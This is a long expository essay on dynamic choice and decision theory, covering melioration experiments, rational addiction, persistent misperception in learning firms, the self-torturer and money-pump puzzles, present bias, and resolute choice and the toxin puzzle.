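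Sims and colleagues therefore argue that a rational learner facing the same evidence would meliorate too. They built a Bayesian program that starts with no bias towards either button. From the record of presses and rewards, it has to infer how many past presses matter, which histories are equivalent, and how likely each button is to give a reward in each case. The program then compares eleven policies, from always meliorating to always maximising, by their predicted rewards over the next 100 presses. Even though it evaluates whole policies that far ahead, it favoured meliorating when it played the game itself.

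The program also received each student's own record after 400 presses. For about half the students, that record suggested that always maximising was the worst of the eleven policies. If the program pressed the buttons at random, it needed more than 20,000 presses to discover that maximising was better, which would take a person nearly 24 hours. Mostly maximising would not have helped, because the occasional meliorating press would then be rewarded almost every time. The program learned much faster if it repeated its previous press three times out of four, since this produced long runs of each button, but players have no reason in the game to try this. Halving the relevant history to five presses made learning about a hundred times faster, in line with the human results.

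The model shows that melioration in this game is poor evidence of short-sightedness, but the model is weaker evidence about how people think. Sims and colleagues found that students whose records contained stronger evidence for maximising later maximised more, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9 for most of the session. But a student who already tends to maximise in long runs will also collect better evidence for it, so the correlation does not establish that the evidence came first.

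The result also depends on the program's starting assumptions, which allow for many possible patterns. People tend to expect simple relationships, such as a payoff that rises steadily with the number of maximising presses. Sims and colleagues accept that this bias could help people to beat their program. They also do not claim that the students or the program explored the game in the best way. The best way was too hard to compute, so the program used a standard rule of thumb that usually picks the policy that looks best and occasionally tries another.

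Uncertainty explains players' responses to the coin-machine hints less well. Players could not tell even from the explicit hint whether the later gain outweighed the two-second wait, but anyone who believed the hint could have found out by using each dispenser for a dozen presses in a row. Most players still did not maximise. Outside the laboratory, people may know the later effects and go ahead regardless. Sims and colleagues say their results do not show whether smoking is rational, since many smokers know the harm.

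### Taking up a habit knowingly

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy modeled such an informed consumer in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). Past consumption adds up to a stock, which fades over time if the person abstains. A larger stock makes the person worse off overall but increases the benefit of consuming more now. The person foresees all this and chooses the lifetime plan with the highest discounted value. In the caviar model's terms, *μ* is 1, and any neglect of later harm comes from the discount factor.

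In a small example with both effects of the stock, drinking in one period creates a habit in the next, and abstaining for one period removes it.

| | Drink | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| No habit | 6 | 5 |
| Habit | 3 | 1 |

The habit lowers both payoffs and widens the immediate advantage of drinking from 1 to 2. A foresighted person with a discount factor below one third starts drinking, knowing they will never stop. A foresighted person with a factor above one half never starts, and would quit at once if they had the habit. Between these values, the best act depends on the past. It is best to keep drinking if one already has the habit and to abstain otherwise, even though the discount factor and payoff table are the same in both cases.

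A meliorator drinks every time, and so does a foresighted person with a discount factor of 0.3. An observer could tell them apart by announcing that drinks will cost 1 more from the next period onwards. A foresighted person without a habit would then abstain today, before the price changes, because the value of drinking falls from about 7.29 to 6.94 while abstaining is still worth 7.14. The meliorator would still drink, because it compares only today's payoffs, which are 6 for drinking and 5 for abstaining.

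Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi applied this kind of test to American smokers in *Is Addiction Rational?* (2001) and found that smokers responded to enacted tax rises before they took effect. This counts against pure melioration as an account of smoking, but it does not establish Becker and Murphy's model. People who foresee the future may still put too much weight on the present, as they do in the model Gruber and Kőszegi favoured.

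### When choices keep a wrong belief in place

An agent's beliefs are part of its state as well. Choices affect them by determining what the agent gets to observe. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, analyse an agent that chooses an action *x* in each period and then observes an outcome

*y* = *α* + *βx* + random noise

The main example is a firm that decides how much to advertise. Its sales would average *α* without advertising, and each unit of advertising adds *β* to that average. The firm knows that the relationship is linear but has to estimate *α* and *β*. If *x* units of advertising cost *x*²/2, a myopic firm sets *x* equal to *b*, its current estimate of *β*.

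Suppose *α* and *β* are both 10, but the firm believes that they are 34 and 6. It buys 6 units of advertising and expects sales of 34 + 36, or 70. Actual sales average 10 + 60, which is also 70. The firm earns 52 per period after costs. It could earn 60 by buying 10 units, but its sales figures give it no reason to suspect a mistake. Any estimate *b* of the slope can persist this way if the firm's estimate of *α* is *α* + *βb* − *b*². Economists call such a steady state a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the firm's action is the best one given its belief and the belief correctly predicts the results of that action.

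A real firm would be uncertain of its estimates, but Kaji and colleagues prove that it still would not eventually find the truth. Random changes in sales would keep shifting the estimates, and the firm would adjust its advertising in response. Sales at different levels of advertising carry information about *β*, but the adjustments shrink too fast to provide enough of it.

Let *D* be the gap between the firm's next level of advertising and its past average, and let *V* be the precision of its slope estimate. Each observation adds roughly *D*² to *V*, so advertising at the usual level reveals nothing new about the slope. Each observation also shifts the slope estimate by roughly *D* × noise / *V*. The myopic firm changes its advertising by the same amount, which gives

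next gap ≈ (1 + noise / *V*) × *D*

The multiplier averages 1, but repeated multiplication tends to shrink the gap, just as a 50% rise and a 40% fall together lowered the price in the market model. A smaller gap gives the firm less information, so the next revision is smaller. The shrinking slows as *V* grows, but the proof shows that *V* still levels off at a finite value. For almost every true pair of *α* and *β*, the firm's slope estimate then settles on a wrong number with probability one.

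The firm has the right equation, updates by Bayes's rule and excludes no possibility in advance. But the result requires a decision rule that responds smoothly to beliefs, including to changes in the slope estimate that don't change the predicted outcome at the current action. Other rules can give different results. In one case that Kaji and colleagues work out, an agent that aims at a target outcome and starts with fairly accurate beliefs learns the truth with probability close to one. A firm that always advertises up to a spending cap learns nothing about the slope, though its error is harmless if the true slope would also justify spending up to the cap.

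The theorem does not specify the size of the error, so a final estimate of 9.99 would count as wrong. A separate result covers large errors. If the firm starts out confident enough in beliefs close to one of the false steady states, it will probably stay near that state for good. Kaji and colleagues also simulated 2,000 advertisers that all began with the same beliefs, centred on the truth, and differed only in their luck. After 5,000 periods the estimates had practically stopped moving, with 56% of the advertisers overestimating their sales without advertising and 44% underestimating them.

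Kaji and colleagues consider myopia a natural assumption for automated bidding and pricing, since such a system maximises whatever per-period objective its designers gave it. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) find that wrong beliefs persist for every discount factor below 1, even when a firm looks ahead optimally. Such a firm would sometimes advertise more or less than seems best today, because the results would improve its later decisions.

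This happens because experiments lose value as the firm becomes more confident. Near a settled belief, a small departure from the usual level of advertising costs little, but the information it brings is also worth little. The optimal policy therefore stays so close to a smooth rule that the same shrinking occurs. In simulations with a discount factor of 0.6 and a true slope of 1, firms that started with an estimate of 0.5 had a median estimate of 0.53 after 1,000 periods, and firms that started at 1.5 had a median of 1.36. From a third starting point, some firms stopped learning near a wrong slope while others continued to learn.

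In this model, then, no policy with a positive chance of discovering the exact truth in ordinary cases is ex ante optimal for an agent that discounts the future at all. The firm can even know from the start that it will end up with a wrong estimate and still have no better policy. Looking ahead raises its expected payoff but doesn't make endless experiments worth their cost.

Only an infinitely patient agent, one that cares about its long-run average payoff, can learn the truth without any loss as measured by that average. It can make its experiments so rare that the average loss from them falls to zero. Kaji and colleagues point out that researchers often judge learning algorithms by this long-run criterion, so an algorithm may count as optimal by that standard and still be a poor choice for an agent that discounts future payoffs.

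The theorems apply when the relationship is linear and stable, the noise is normally distributed, and the agent learns only from its own results. A firm that could also study its competitors' sales, or that was ordered to run an experiment, might well discover the true slope.

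## Can choices that each look harmless add up to a result the agent rejects?

In the Harvard game, players did badly partly because they could not easily discover how their choices changed later rewards. Philosophers have also described agents who know exactly what every choice will lead to, whose tastes never change, and who still seem to reach a terrible result by sensible steps.

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994). A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes electric current through him. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the increments are too small for him to feel. At the start of each week he may try out different settings, after which the dial returns to where it was. He can then leave it there or receive $10,000 for advancing it by one setting, but he can never turn it down. Reaching setting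 1,000 takes a little over 19 years and earns him $10 million. In White's (2017) telling, he is by then in so much pain that he would give all the money back to have the device switched off.

The argument that he will get there has four premises:

1. He cares only about money and pain.
2. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers stopping at the higher of the two.
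3. He prefers stopping at 0 to stopping at 1,000.
4. A rational person takes an available option that they prefer.

So he advances every week and ends up at a setting he likes less than the one he started at. He prefers each setting to the one below it, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Most people would share these preferences, even though they are circular.

Forecasting his own later choices does not tell him where he ought to stop. Suppose he welcomes every step up to setting 200, but beyond that he would accept a further rise for the money only if it were fewer than 30 settings. He works backwards from the top of the dial. From 971 or above he would go on to 1,000. At 970 he would stop, because he knows that one more step leads to 1,000. From anywhere between 941 and 969 he would go on to 970, and at 940 he would stop. The stopping points continue down the dial at intervals of 30 until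 they reach 220, so if he starts at 0 he stops at 220 with $2.2 million. If the dial had ten extra settings at the top, the same reasoning would stop him at 200, even though he never goes near the extra settings. At 220 he would still prefer 221 if he could count on stopping there. Backward induction gave sensible answers for the machine because every outcome had a value, but circular preferences do not give outcomes such values.

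### The money pump

The standard argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump, which Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives a version with computers. Alex prefers type A to type B, type B to type C, and type C to type A, and would pay a dollar each time to swap a computer for the preferred type. Alex owns a type C computer and has $100. A trader offers a B for the C and a dollar, then an A for the B and a dollar, then a C for the A and a dollar. Alex accepts each offer and ends up with the original computer and $97.

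In this version the offers come as a surprise, but more elaborate versions also work against an agent who foresees every offer. Many decision theorists conclude that rational preferences cannot be cyclic. That conclusion is of little help to the self-torturer, because it implies that at least one of his preferences is mistaken without identifying which one or explaining why it looked reasonable.

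### Do neighbouring settings really feel the same?

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, reject the premise that he should always prefer the higher of two neighbouring settings. Suppose he tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each as "slightly painful" or "moderately painful". He might call one setting "slightly painful" on 96.3% of trials and the next on 96%. Since he can easily tell the bottom of the dial from the top, the frequencies must change somewhere in between. That change is evidence of a difference in pain that he misses when he compares two neighbours directly. Once he takes it into account, the money will at some point stop making up for the pain.

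Quinn hoped to avoid this by making the increments even smaller, so that even indirect comparisons would reveal no difference between neighbouring settings. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), defend the puzzle but show that this is impossible. If neighbouring settings compared in the same way with every other setting, 0 would be indistinguishable from 1, therefore from 2, and so on up to 1,000.

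The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2016) argues that if 100 equal steps together do more harm than good, then the average step does too. So if the early steps were worth taking, some later one was not. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, compares this with the textbook analysis of pollution, in which some pollution is worth the benefits that come with it, but beyond a certain level each extra unit does more harm than good.

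For example, suppose that the money from *n* steps is worth 20√*n* to the man, and that the pain costs him *n*.

| Setting | Money received | Value of money | Cost of pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | $1 million | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 101 | $1.01 million | 200.9975 | 101 | 99.9975 |
| 400 | $4 million | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 1,000 | $10 million | 632 | 1,000 | −368 |

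The agent should stop at 100. He would lose only 0.0025 by taking the next step, and no single step on the dial loses him as much as 0.7, but he would lose 468 in total by going from 100 to 1,000.

Among several replies, Tenenbaum and Raffman say that the man may care only about how he feels now, in which case it doesn't matter how he would describe the same current on other occasions. They also say that he might want to give all the money back before he reaches a step that isn't worth taking. This second reply assumes what is in dispute, because if a single number scored each setting, that number could not fall below its starting value unless some earlier step had lowered it.

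Tenenbaum and Raffman's smoking example is harder to answer. Suppose each cigarette carries an independent one in 10,000 chance of starting a fatal cancer. One cigarette hardly matters, but smoking 10,000 raises the chance to about 63%. The damage does not build up, so each cigarette is the same gamble. If each is also equally enjoyable, an agent who maximises expected utility must smoke all of them or none, unless the risk and the pleasure balance exactly. Tenenbaum and Raffman think someone who smokes a few and then quits can be perfectly rational. Under expected utility theory, that person can be rational if the first few cigarettes are the most enjoyable.

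They also appeal to a principle they call Non-Segmentation, which says that a rational self-torturer must stop somewhere in the series but may take any one of its steps if it is offered alone. In their example, Barry has chronic back pain and can get $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. It seems fine for Barry to accept, however bad his back already is. Budolfson makes the case harder by supposing that a person starts at the best setting, knows it, and can take one more step for $10,000 before the experiment ends. Even then, taking the money can seem reasonable.

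Non-Segmentation contradicts Hammond's premise that an agent should choose the same way in a subtree whether it stands alone or belongs to a larger tree, so anyone who accepts Non-Segmentation must give up part of the usual case for expected utility. But judging by the table, Budolfson's example may have another explanation. A loss of 0.0025 is very hard to tell from a small gain, so people's confidence that the extra step is harmless is weak evidence that it is an improvement. An agent would take all 1,000 steps if it followed the general rule that an option is better when it is significantly better in one way and not significantly worse in any other.

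### Projects with no decisive moment

Tenenbaum and Raffman trace the puzzle to what they call vague projects, which people complete over time without any definite point at which they succeed or fail. Writing a book is their main example. It meets five conditions:

1. Finishing the book takes many separate acts of work.
2. The writer could have skipped any one of those acts and still finished.
3. On many occasions the writer would rather do something else, given how unlikely it is that this bit of work will make the difference.
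4. A writer who did something else on all those occasions would not finish.
5. The writer would rather work at every opportunity than not write the book at all.

A commuter who needs milk and passes seven shops on the way home can skip any of the first six, but must stop at the seventh if they still have none. The writer never faces a last chance like this, because however little of the book is written, one more newspaper article will not ruin it.

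On their account, a vague project requires the agent to do enough over the whole period. It also gives the agent many permissions to work on the project at a given moment, even when something else would be better if that moment stood alone. A writer can put down the newspaper at four o'clock or read one more article without making a mistake. Someone who never uses these permissions is irrational, even though there may be no particular moment when they went wrong.

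The self-torturer has two such projects: living a life without much pain and making a reasonable amount of money. The first gives him permission to refuse an offer, but he can't refuse them all and still make a reasonable amount of money. He is rational as long as he stops at a point that satisfies both projects. Barry gets only one offer. His choice is not part of a series that threatens a life without much pain, so he has no special permission to refuse. The account therefore satisfies Non-Segmentation without giving the self-torturer any unusual desires.

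The account does not tell him when to stop, which Tenenbaum and Raffman consider normal. A person who takes a break from writing a memo to browse the web usually stops in time to finish it, without calculating the last second at which it is safe to stop. One might object that there must still be such a second, and that the best choice is to stop then. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, a post on The Brains Blog, Tenenbaum considers this objection using the example of someone who listens to the radio while baking. The book that the post introduces uses the self-torturer to argue against it. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that even if the writer needed some exact set of working sessions to finish the book, the writer could not have identified it, so it has no bearing on whether the writer chose rationally.

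Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016), objects that the argument may rest on the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, though removing them all does. If vague projects are only instances of that paradox, they are a problem for everyone who reasons with vague words and give no special reason to revise the theory of choice. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that the self-torturer has to decide not only which pains count as unbearable but also, at each step, whether a small increase in pain is worth the money. That is a real difference, but his confidence that the increase is always worth the money looks very much like the confidence that removing one grain never matters.

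### Ruling out the terrible settings

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou accepts that the man's preferences can be both cyclic and rational, which means the puzzle needs restating. In *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, Andreou (2015) considers it misleading to say that the man's final option serves his preferences worse than his starting point did. When preferences form a cycle, every option is worse than some other option, so the same complaint would apply wherever he stopped.

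In a later book, *Choosing Well* (2023), Andreou adds that people not only compare options with each other but also sort them into categories such as terrible, good and fantastic. The ranking of these categories is not circular, even though their boundaries are vague. On this view, it is irrational for the man to end up in a lower category when a higher one was available. Wherever he stops, he must pass up a setting he prefers, but he does not have to end up in agony.

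Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, argues that preferences alone can rule out the bad endings if the agent applies them to the whole series. One option "covers" another if the agent prefers it both to that option and to everything that option beats. The rule is never to end up with a covered option when one can foresee it. Setting 1,000 presumably beats only the settings just below it. Setting 100 beats those as well, and the man prefers it to 1,000, so 100 covers 1,000. It also covers 0, since it beats 0 and all the painful settings that 0 beats. The rule excludes both ends of the dial and leaves some range in the middle. In Alex's case, the original computer with $100 covers the same computer with $97.

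Thoma treats neither preferences nor categories as the final standard, because people form both from more basic attitudes, such as wanting less pain and more money, and can make mistakes in doing so. Someone who prefers an option they call okay to one they call great has probably made such a mistake.

A defender of a single scale of value can also explain the categories, by saying that the fantastic settings are those near the top of the curve. Budolfson doubts that either theory would be much use to a person wearing the device, since an hour with each setting would not show what it is like to live for years with that pain and that much money. He suggests that the person advance until they can tell they have passed the best point, and then stop. In the numerical example, overshooting by 20 settings would lower the outcome's value by less than one point out of 100. The advice relies on the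 person noticing before the pain becomes severe, because the dial cannot be turned back.

### Abraham at the foot of the mountain

A series of defensible choices can go wrong when options are incommensurable, even if preferences are not cyclic and the differences between options are not tiny. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a woman called Kay for whom a six-day beach holiday with her children is neither better nor worse than a two-month painting course. If the two were equally good, a seventh day at the beach would make the holiday better than the course. For Kay it doesn't, so the options are incommensurable.

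The philosopher John Broome applies this idea to the biblical story in which God commands Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. Broome assumes that obeying God and saving Isaac are values too different to weigh against each other. Abraham may therefore reasonably set out. At the foot of the mountain he faces the same two values, so he may reasonably turn back. But the journey has already damaged Isaac's trust in him, and these two permissible choices lead to a definitely worse outcome than staying home would have.

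The extra harm did not make turning back the wrong choice at the mountain, for the same reason that losing a day at the beach would not settle Kay's decision. Abraham made only two choices and could see the difference between every pair of outcomes, but his choices still went wrong in combination.

### Satan's apple

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne describe a case in which nothing is wrong with the agent's preferences. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve. She may eat all the slices she takes, but she must leave the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many. Staying matters most to her, and after that she wants as much apple as possible.

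Satan advises Eve to consider one slice at a time. If she takes only finitely many of the others, one more slice gives her more apple and no penalty. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she has to leave the Garden anyway and may as well have the extra slice. Taking the slice is better in both cases, and the same is true of every slice, but if she follows the advice each time, she has to leave the Garden. She can decide about all the slices within a minute by spending half a minute on the first, a quarter of a minute on the second, and so on.

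Looking ahead doesn't help Eve, because taking the current slice is better whatever she expects to do later. She can't work backwards either, since there is no last slice. The Bellman equations still worked for the machine that ran for ever, because discounting made distant rounds matter less and less. But Eve's penalty depends on whether she takes infinitely many slices. If she refused any finite number of them and took the rest, she would still have to leave, so she would do no better than by taking them all.

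### Is the agent at fault, or is there no best policy?

Comparing whole policies solves Abraham's problem. Before leaving home, he has three options: stay, go through with the sacrifice, or set out and turn back. The last is worse than staying, so he can rule it out and choose freely between the other two. At the mountain, staying home is no longer an option, so comparing the remaining options doesn't reveal that turning back is a mistake. The solution requires him to keep to his choice once he arrives, as Michael Bratman's theory of planning recommends.

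The same comparison protects Alex from a sure loss, because accepting all three trades leaves Alex with the same computer and $3 less than accepting none. It does not settle which computer Alex should own, because Alex prefers type B with $99 to type C with $100, type A with $98 to type B with $99, and type C with $100 to type A with $98. The fault lies in these cyclic preferences, and choosing a policy only limits the loss they can cause.

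If a single scale of value underlies the self-torturer's choices, he has a best policy, but he could also find it act by act. If he valued each step correctly, he would take the hundredth and refuse the next. His mistake would be to treat many small losses as zero, and thinking about the whole series might help him notice it. If his preferences really are cyclic, he has 1,001 possible stopping points and prefers some other point to each of them. Calling these points policies only restates the puzzle, so he needs a further rule, such as Andreou's or Thoma's. A single scale is the simpler explanation of the original case, though the smoking example remains a better reason to doubt such a scale.

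A policy also has to be under somebody's control. The University of Reading's *Why long-term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) applies the puzzle to climate policy. A small rise in British aviation taxes could eliminate jobs at a regional airport and make a negligible difference to the climate, but judging every such measure in isolation is a mistake. A government can correct that mistake for its own measures, but it cannot choose the policies of other governments whose emissions count, whereas the self-torturer makes every choice himself.

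Eve ranks every outcome consistently, but she has no best policy. Suppose each slice is half of what remains of the apple. Taking ten slices gives her 99.9% of it, eleven gives her slightly more, and every finite number is worse than the next. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that if she has to decide about all the slices at once, she should simply pick one of the good options. If she decides slice by slice and can't bind herself, she may lose the Garden without making a mistake at any moment. A policy of taking ten slices would keep her in the Garden, provided she can still refuse the eleventh when Satan offers it.

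## Should an agent keep to a plan it would no longer choose?

Many good plans have the same weakness as Eve's plan to stop at ten slices. When the time comes to carry them out, the agent would prefer to do something else, even though everything has gone as expected.

Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* retells an example that Hammond published in 1976. A person is wondering whether to try an addictive drug. They would most like to take it while it is harmless and then stop. Their second choice is never to start, and they least want to become an addict. But if they start, they will become addicted and will then prefer to continue.

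A naive agent, which does not foresee this change of mind, starts taking the drug intending to stop, but ends up addicted. A sophisticated agent discards every plan it would not follow and picks the best of the rest, so it never starts. A resolute agent takes the drug and then stops because that was the plan. By the person's original ranking, the naive agent gets the worst outcome, the sophisticated agent the middle one and the resolute agent the best.

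### Ten on Friday or fifteen on Saturday

Suppose a person can take a reward of 10 on Friday or wait for 15 on Saturday. They multiply every payoff after today by 0.6, however long the delay.

| Day of judgement | 10 on Friday | 15 on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 6 | 9 |
| Friday | 10 | 9 |

On Monday they prefer to wait, but by Friday they no longer do. Economists call this present bias, and an ordinary discount factor does not produce it. Someone who multiplied payoffs by 0.6 for each day of delay would be more impatient, but would prefer the earlier reward on both days, valuing the two rewards at about 1.30 and 1.17 on Monday and at 10 and 9 on Friday.

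The economist Robert Strotz analysed such reversals in 1956, using a consumer who plans spending over time. Among rules that discount a payoff according to its delay, only those that use a constant factor per period always avoid reversals. Strotz's consumer may fail to notice the conflict (naive choice), adopt what Strotz called consistent planning (sophisticated choice), or find a way to bind their later self.

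In the example, the naive person plans to wait and then takes the 10. The sophisticated person expects to take the 10 too but, with only these options, can do no better. They act differently if a friend offers on Monday to lock the Friday reward away for a fee of 2, which would leave 13 on Saturday. The sophisticated person accepts, because on Monday the 13 is worth 7.8, more than the 6 they otherwise expect. The naive person sees no reason to pay, because they expect to receive the full 15 anyway.

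| | Receives without the lock | Receives if offered the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 10 | 10 |
| Sophisticated | 10 | 13 |
| Resolute | 15 | 15 |

Foresight can also make things worse. If there is also a reward of 7 on Thursday, and the person can take only one of the three rewards, the naive person compares 7 with 0.6 × 15, or 9, on Thursday and waits, but then takes the 10 on Friday. The sophisticated person knows that waiting means getting 10 on Friday, which is worth 6 on Thursday, and so takes the 7. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin described this effect in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999).

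The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates several ways to bind oneself with the example of someone who always means to save for retirement but prefers one more small indulgence whenever a chance to save comes up. They might join a workplace scheme that starts in a month, takes part of their pay automatically, and charges a penalty for withdrawals. The delay helps because a present-biased person agrees more easily to a sacrifice that begins later. If no scheme exists and they hate breaking promises, they can promise a friend that they will save. Odysseus went further and removed the option of giving in by having his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens.

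Other methods change how the chooser thinks. In a story by Derek Parfit, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so threats no longer affect him and the robber gains nothing by carrying them out. Robert Nozick suggested letting a single act stand for a pattern. If a second helping at dinner comes to symbolise overeating in general, a person may refuse it, even though one helping would barely affect their weight.

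### A gamble that looks better after the draw

An agent's attitude to risk can also lead it to abandon a plan, as in the earlier example with two coin tosses.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory adds a risk function, *r*, to the usual probabilities and utilities. For a gamble with three outcomes, its value is:

*u*(worst) + *r*(chance of at least the middle outcome) × [*u*(middle) − *u*(worst)] + *r*(chance of the best outcome) × [*u*(best) − *u*(middle)]

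If *r*(*p*) is *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) is *p*², a gamble is worth what the agent could expect from playing it twice and keeping the worse result, so the agent is cautious.

Now take an urn with 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, which Lotito borrows from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. At 9:00 the agent will draw a ball. An orange ball brings a prize with a utility of 1. A white ball brings a choice between the same prize for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of a prize worth 2 and a 1/11 chance of nothing. At 8:55 the agent plans what to do if the ball is white. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the options have these values:

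| | At 8:55 | At 9:05, after drawing white |
|---|---|---|
| Take the sure prize | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 | 2 × (10/11)² ≈ 1.65 |

Before the draw, gambling gives a 10% chance of the larger prize, which squaring reduces to a weight of 1%. After a white ball, the chance rises to 10/11, and its weight is about 83%. The agent therefore plans to take the sure prize but prefers to gamble once a white ball is drawn. An agent that maximised expected utility would choose the gamble at both times, because the gamble's expected utility is 1.09 before the draw and about 1.82 after a white ball.

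The 8:55 plan also depends on what the orange balls pay. If they paid nothing, the sure prize would be worth 0.0121 and the gamble 0.02, so the agent would plan to gamble. This is the Allais paradox, in which people avoid a small risk of getting nothing when they could have a certain prize, but accept the same extra risk when they will probably get nothing anyway. The British Society for the Philosophy of Science's review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* notes that most people have such preferences, though this may have no bearing on how they ought to choose.

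A naive agent plans to take the sure prize but gambles if the ball is white, so it thinks its plan is worth 1 but follows one worth 0.9901. A sophisticated agent foresees the gamble and would give up as much as 0.0099 to prevent it. A resolute agent takes the sure prize after drawing white. An updateless agent would take it too, because it would still score its policies as it did at 8:55.

The economist Mark Machina proposed a way to keep the plan without overruling any preference. On Machina's account, an agent that has drawn white has already borne the risk attached to the orange balls, and that risk still matters to the remaining choice. At 9:05 the agent therefore still compares 1 with 0.9901 and prefers the sure prize. Lotito treats this as substantially equivalent to resolute choice, and both approaches lead to the same acts. But Lotito's resolute agent knowingly takes an option it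 now likes less, while Machina's agent still prefers the planned option.

### The case for resoluteness

Edward McClennen's main argument is that sophisticated agents pay for an outcome they could get for free. In *The feasibility of resolute choice*, McClennen (1990) imagines an entrepreneur who offers to act for the agent for a modest fee. If the entrepreneur charges 0.005 to ensure that the agent takes the sure prize, a sophisticated agent accepts and ends up with 0.995 whichever ball it draws, while a resolute agent pays no fee and ends up with 1. The fee for the Friday lock likewise leaves the sophisticated person with 13 instead of 15.

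McClennen and David Gauthier use cases like these to argue that a rational agent follows whichever method of deliberation best serves its concerns, and that choosing the best act at every moment is not always that method.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) is the standard test. A billionaire offers a person a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay in the morning, and the person can keep the money even if they then decide not to drink. The rules exclude outside incentives and tricks such as hiring a hypnotist.

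Most people would drink the toxin for a million dollars, but by the afternoon they either have the money or they don't, and drinking would only make them ill for a day. Someone who foresees this expects not to drink, and so cannot sincerely intend to. A sophisticated agent therefore stays healthy and gets no money. On McClennen's and Gauthier's view, a rational agent can form the intention because it really will drink, so it gets a million dollars and a day of illness. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that superstition could have the same effect, if a person feared that keeping the money without drinking would bring bad luck, though nobody can plan to be superstitious.

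A naive agent would do best in the toxin case. If it failed to foresee that it would refuse to drink the toxin, it could form the intention to drink, collect the million and then not drink. This is a problem for anyone who infers from the payoffs in one case that a way of deliberating is rational. McClennen and Gauthier need the broader claim that resoluteness does well across the problems an agent can expect to face. The drug example shows that naive choice does not do well across those problems.

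Gauthier also argues that an agent should keep a plan only if carrying it out is better than what the agent could have expected had it never adopted the plan. Drinking the toxin passes this test, because a million dollars and a day of illness are better than neither. Carrying out some threats fails the test. Kavka's puzzle grew out of his work on nuclear deterrence, where a state may benefit from intending to retaliate but gain nothing by doing it. If the enemy attacks anyway, retaliation may leave the state worse off than if it had never made the threat, in which case the test gives it no reason to retaliate.

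Philosophers widely agree that the self-torturer should refuse the next $10,000 at some point, but they disagree about whether to drink the toxin. Many think drinking is plainly irrational, so they count the puzzle against McClennen and Gauthier.

### Bratman and regret

Michael Bratman defends a weaker view. People rely on plans to coordinate their lives, so they are under general rational pressure to keep a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. A planner should also consider how they will see matters when the plan is complete, or at suitable stages if it is ongoing. Other things equal, they should not change a plan in a way they will later regret.

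This no-regret condition supports waiting for the 15. By Sunday, both rewards are in the past, and a person who took the 10 will wish they had waited. The condition does not support drinking the toxin, because the next day a person who drank it will see that they already had the money and made themselves ill for nothing. Bratman uses this difference in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998) to recommend resisting temptation without recommending the toxin.

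The condition is less helpful with the urn. An agent that draws white and gambles has a 10/11 chance of winning the larger prize and feeling no regret, and a 1/11 chance of winning nothing and regretting the gamble. Whether it should gamble depends on how much weight it should give that possible regret, which is part of the same disagreement about risk.

Regret also depends on when one looks back. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses people who care more about future pleasures than past ones. In its example, Massimo can have a long massage early or a shorter one later. If he chooses the early one, then once it is over he will for a time wish he still had the shorter one to look forward to. If he chooses the later one, he may eventually regret having had less pleasure overall. Bratman's condition must therefore specify which moment matters. The end of the plan is a natural choice for Massimo,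 but it isn't available for an ongoing policy, which has no end.

Bratman does not treat avoiding regret as an absolute rule, because regret can be misguided. In later work he moves away from the idea that a rational planner acts against their present preferences, and suggests instead there may be rational pressure to change those preferences. On this view, the person who waits on Friday has come to prefer waiting.

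If saving for retirement is a vague project in Tenenbaum and Raffman's sense, the saver may not need a fixed plan. This reasoning works less well for the rewards on Friday and Saturday, where a single choice decides the outcome.

### Can the agent carry the plan out?

McClennen also sets out the objection that resolute choice is not feasible. It holds that an agent at a decision point will always choose as it would if it had arrived there with no past. People can make resolutions but cannot carry them out, so those who try to be resolute end up behaving like naive agents. If so, a sophisticated agent that pays the entrepreneur wastes no money, because it could never have got the same result for free.

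The objection seems too strong as a claim about everyone, because people do sometimes keep resolutions they would rather break. A critic could reply that anyone who keeps a resolution must, on balance, have preferred to keep it. But that reply makes it impossible by definition to act against a preference, and a resolute theorist could accept the definition and still recommend waiting on Friday.

A plan can be more or less feasible for a particular agent. Suppose that on Monday a person believes there is a probability *q* that they would keep a resolution to wait. Relying on it gives them an expected payoff of 15*q* + 10(1 − *q*), compared with 13 if they pay for the lock, so the resolution is better only if *q* is above 0.6. For the person considering the drug, *q* may be close to zero, because addiction changes the person who would have to stop.

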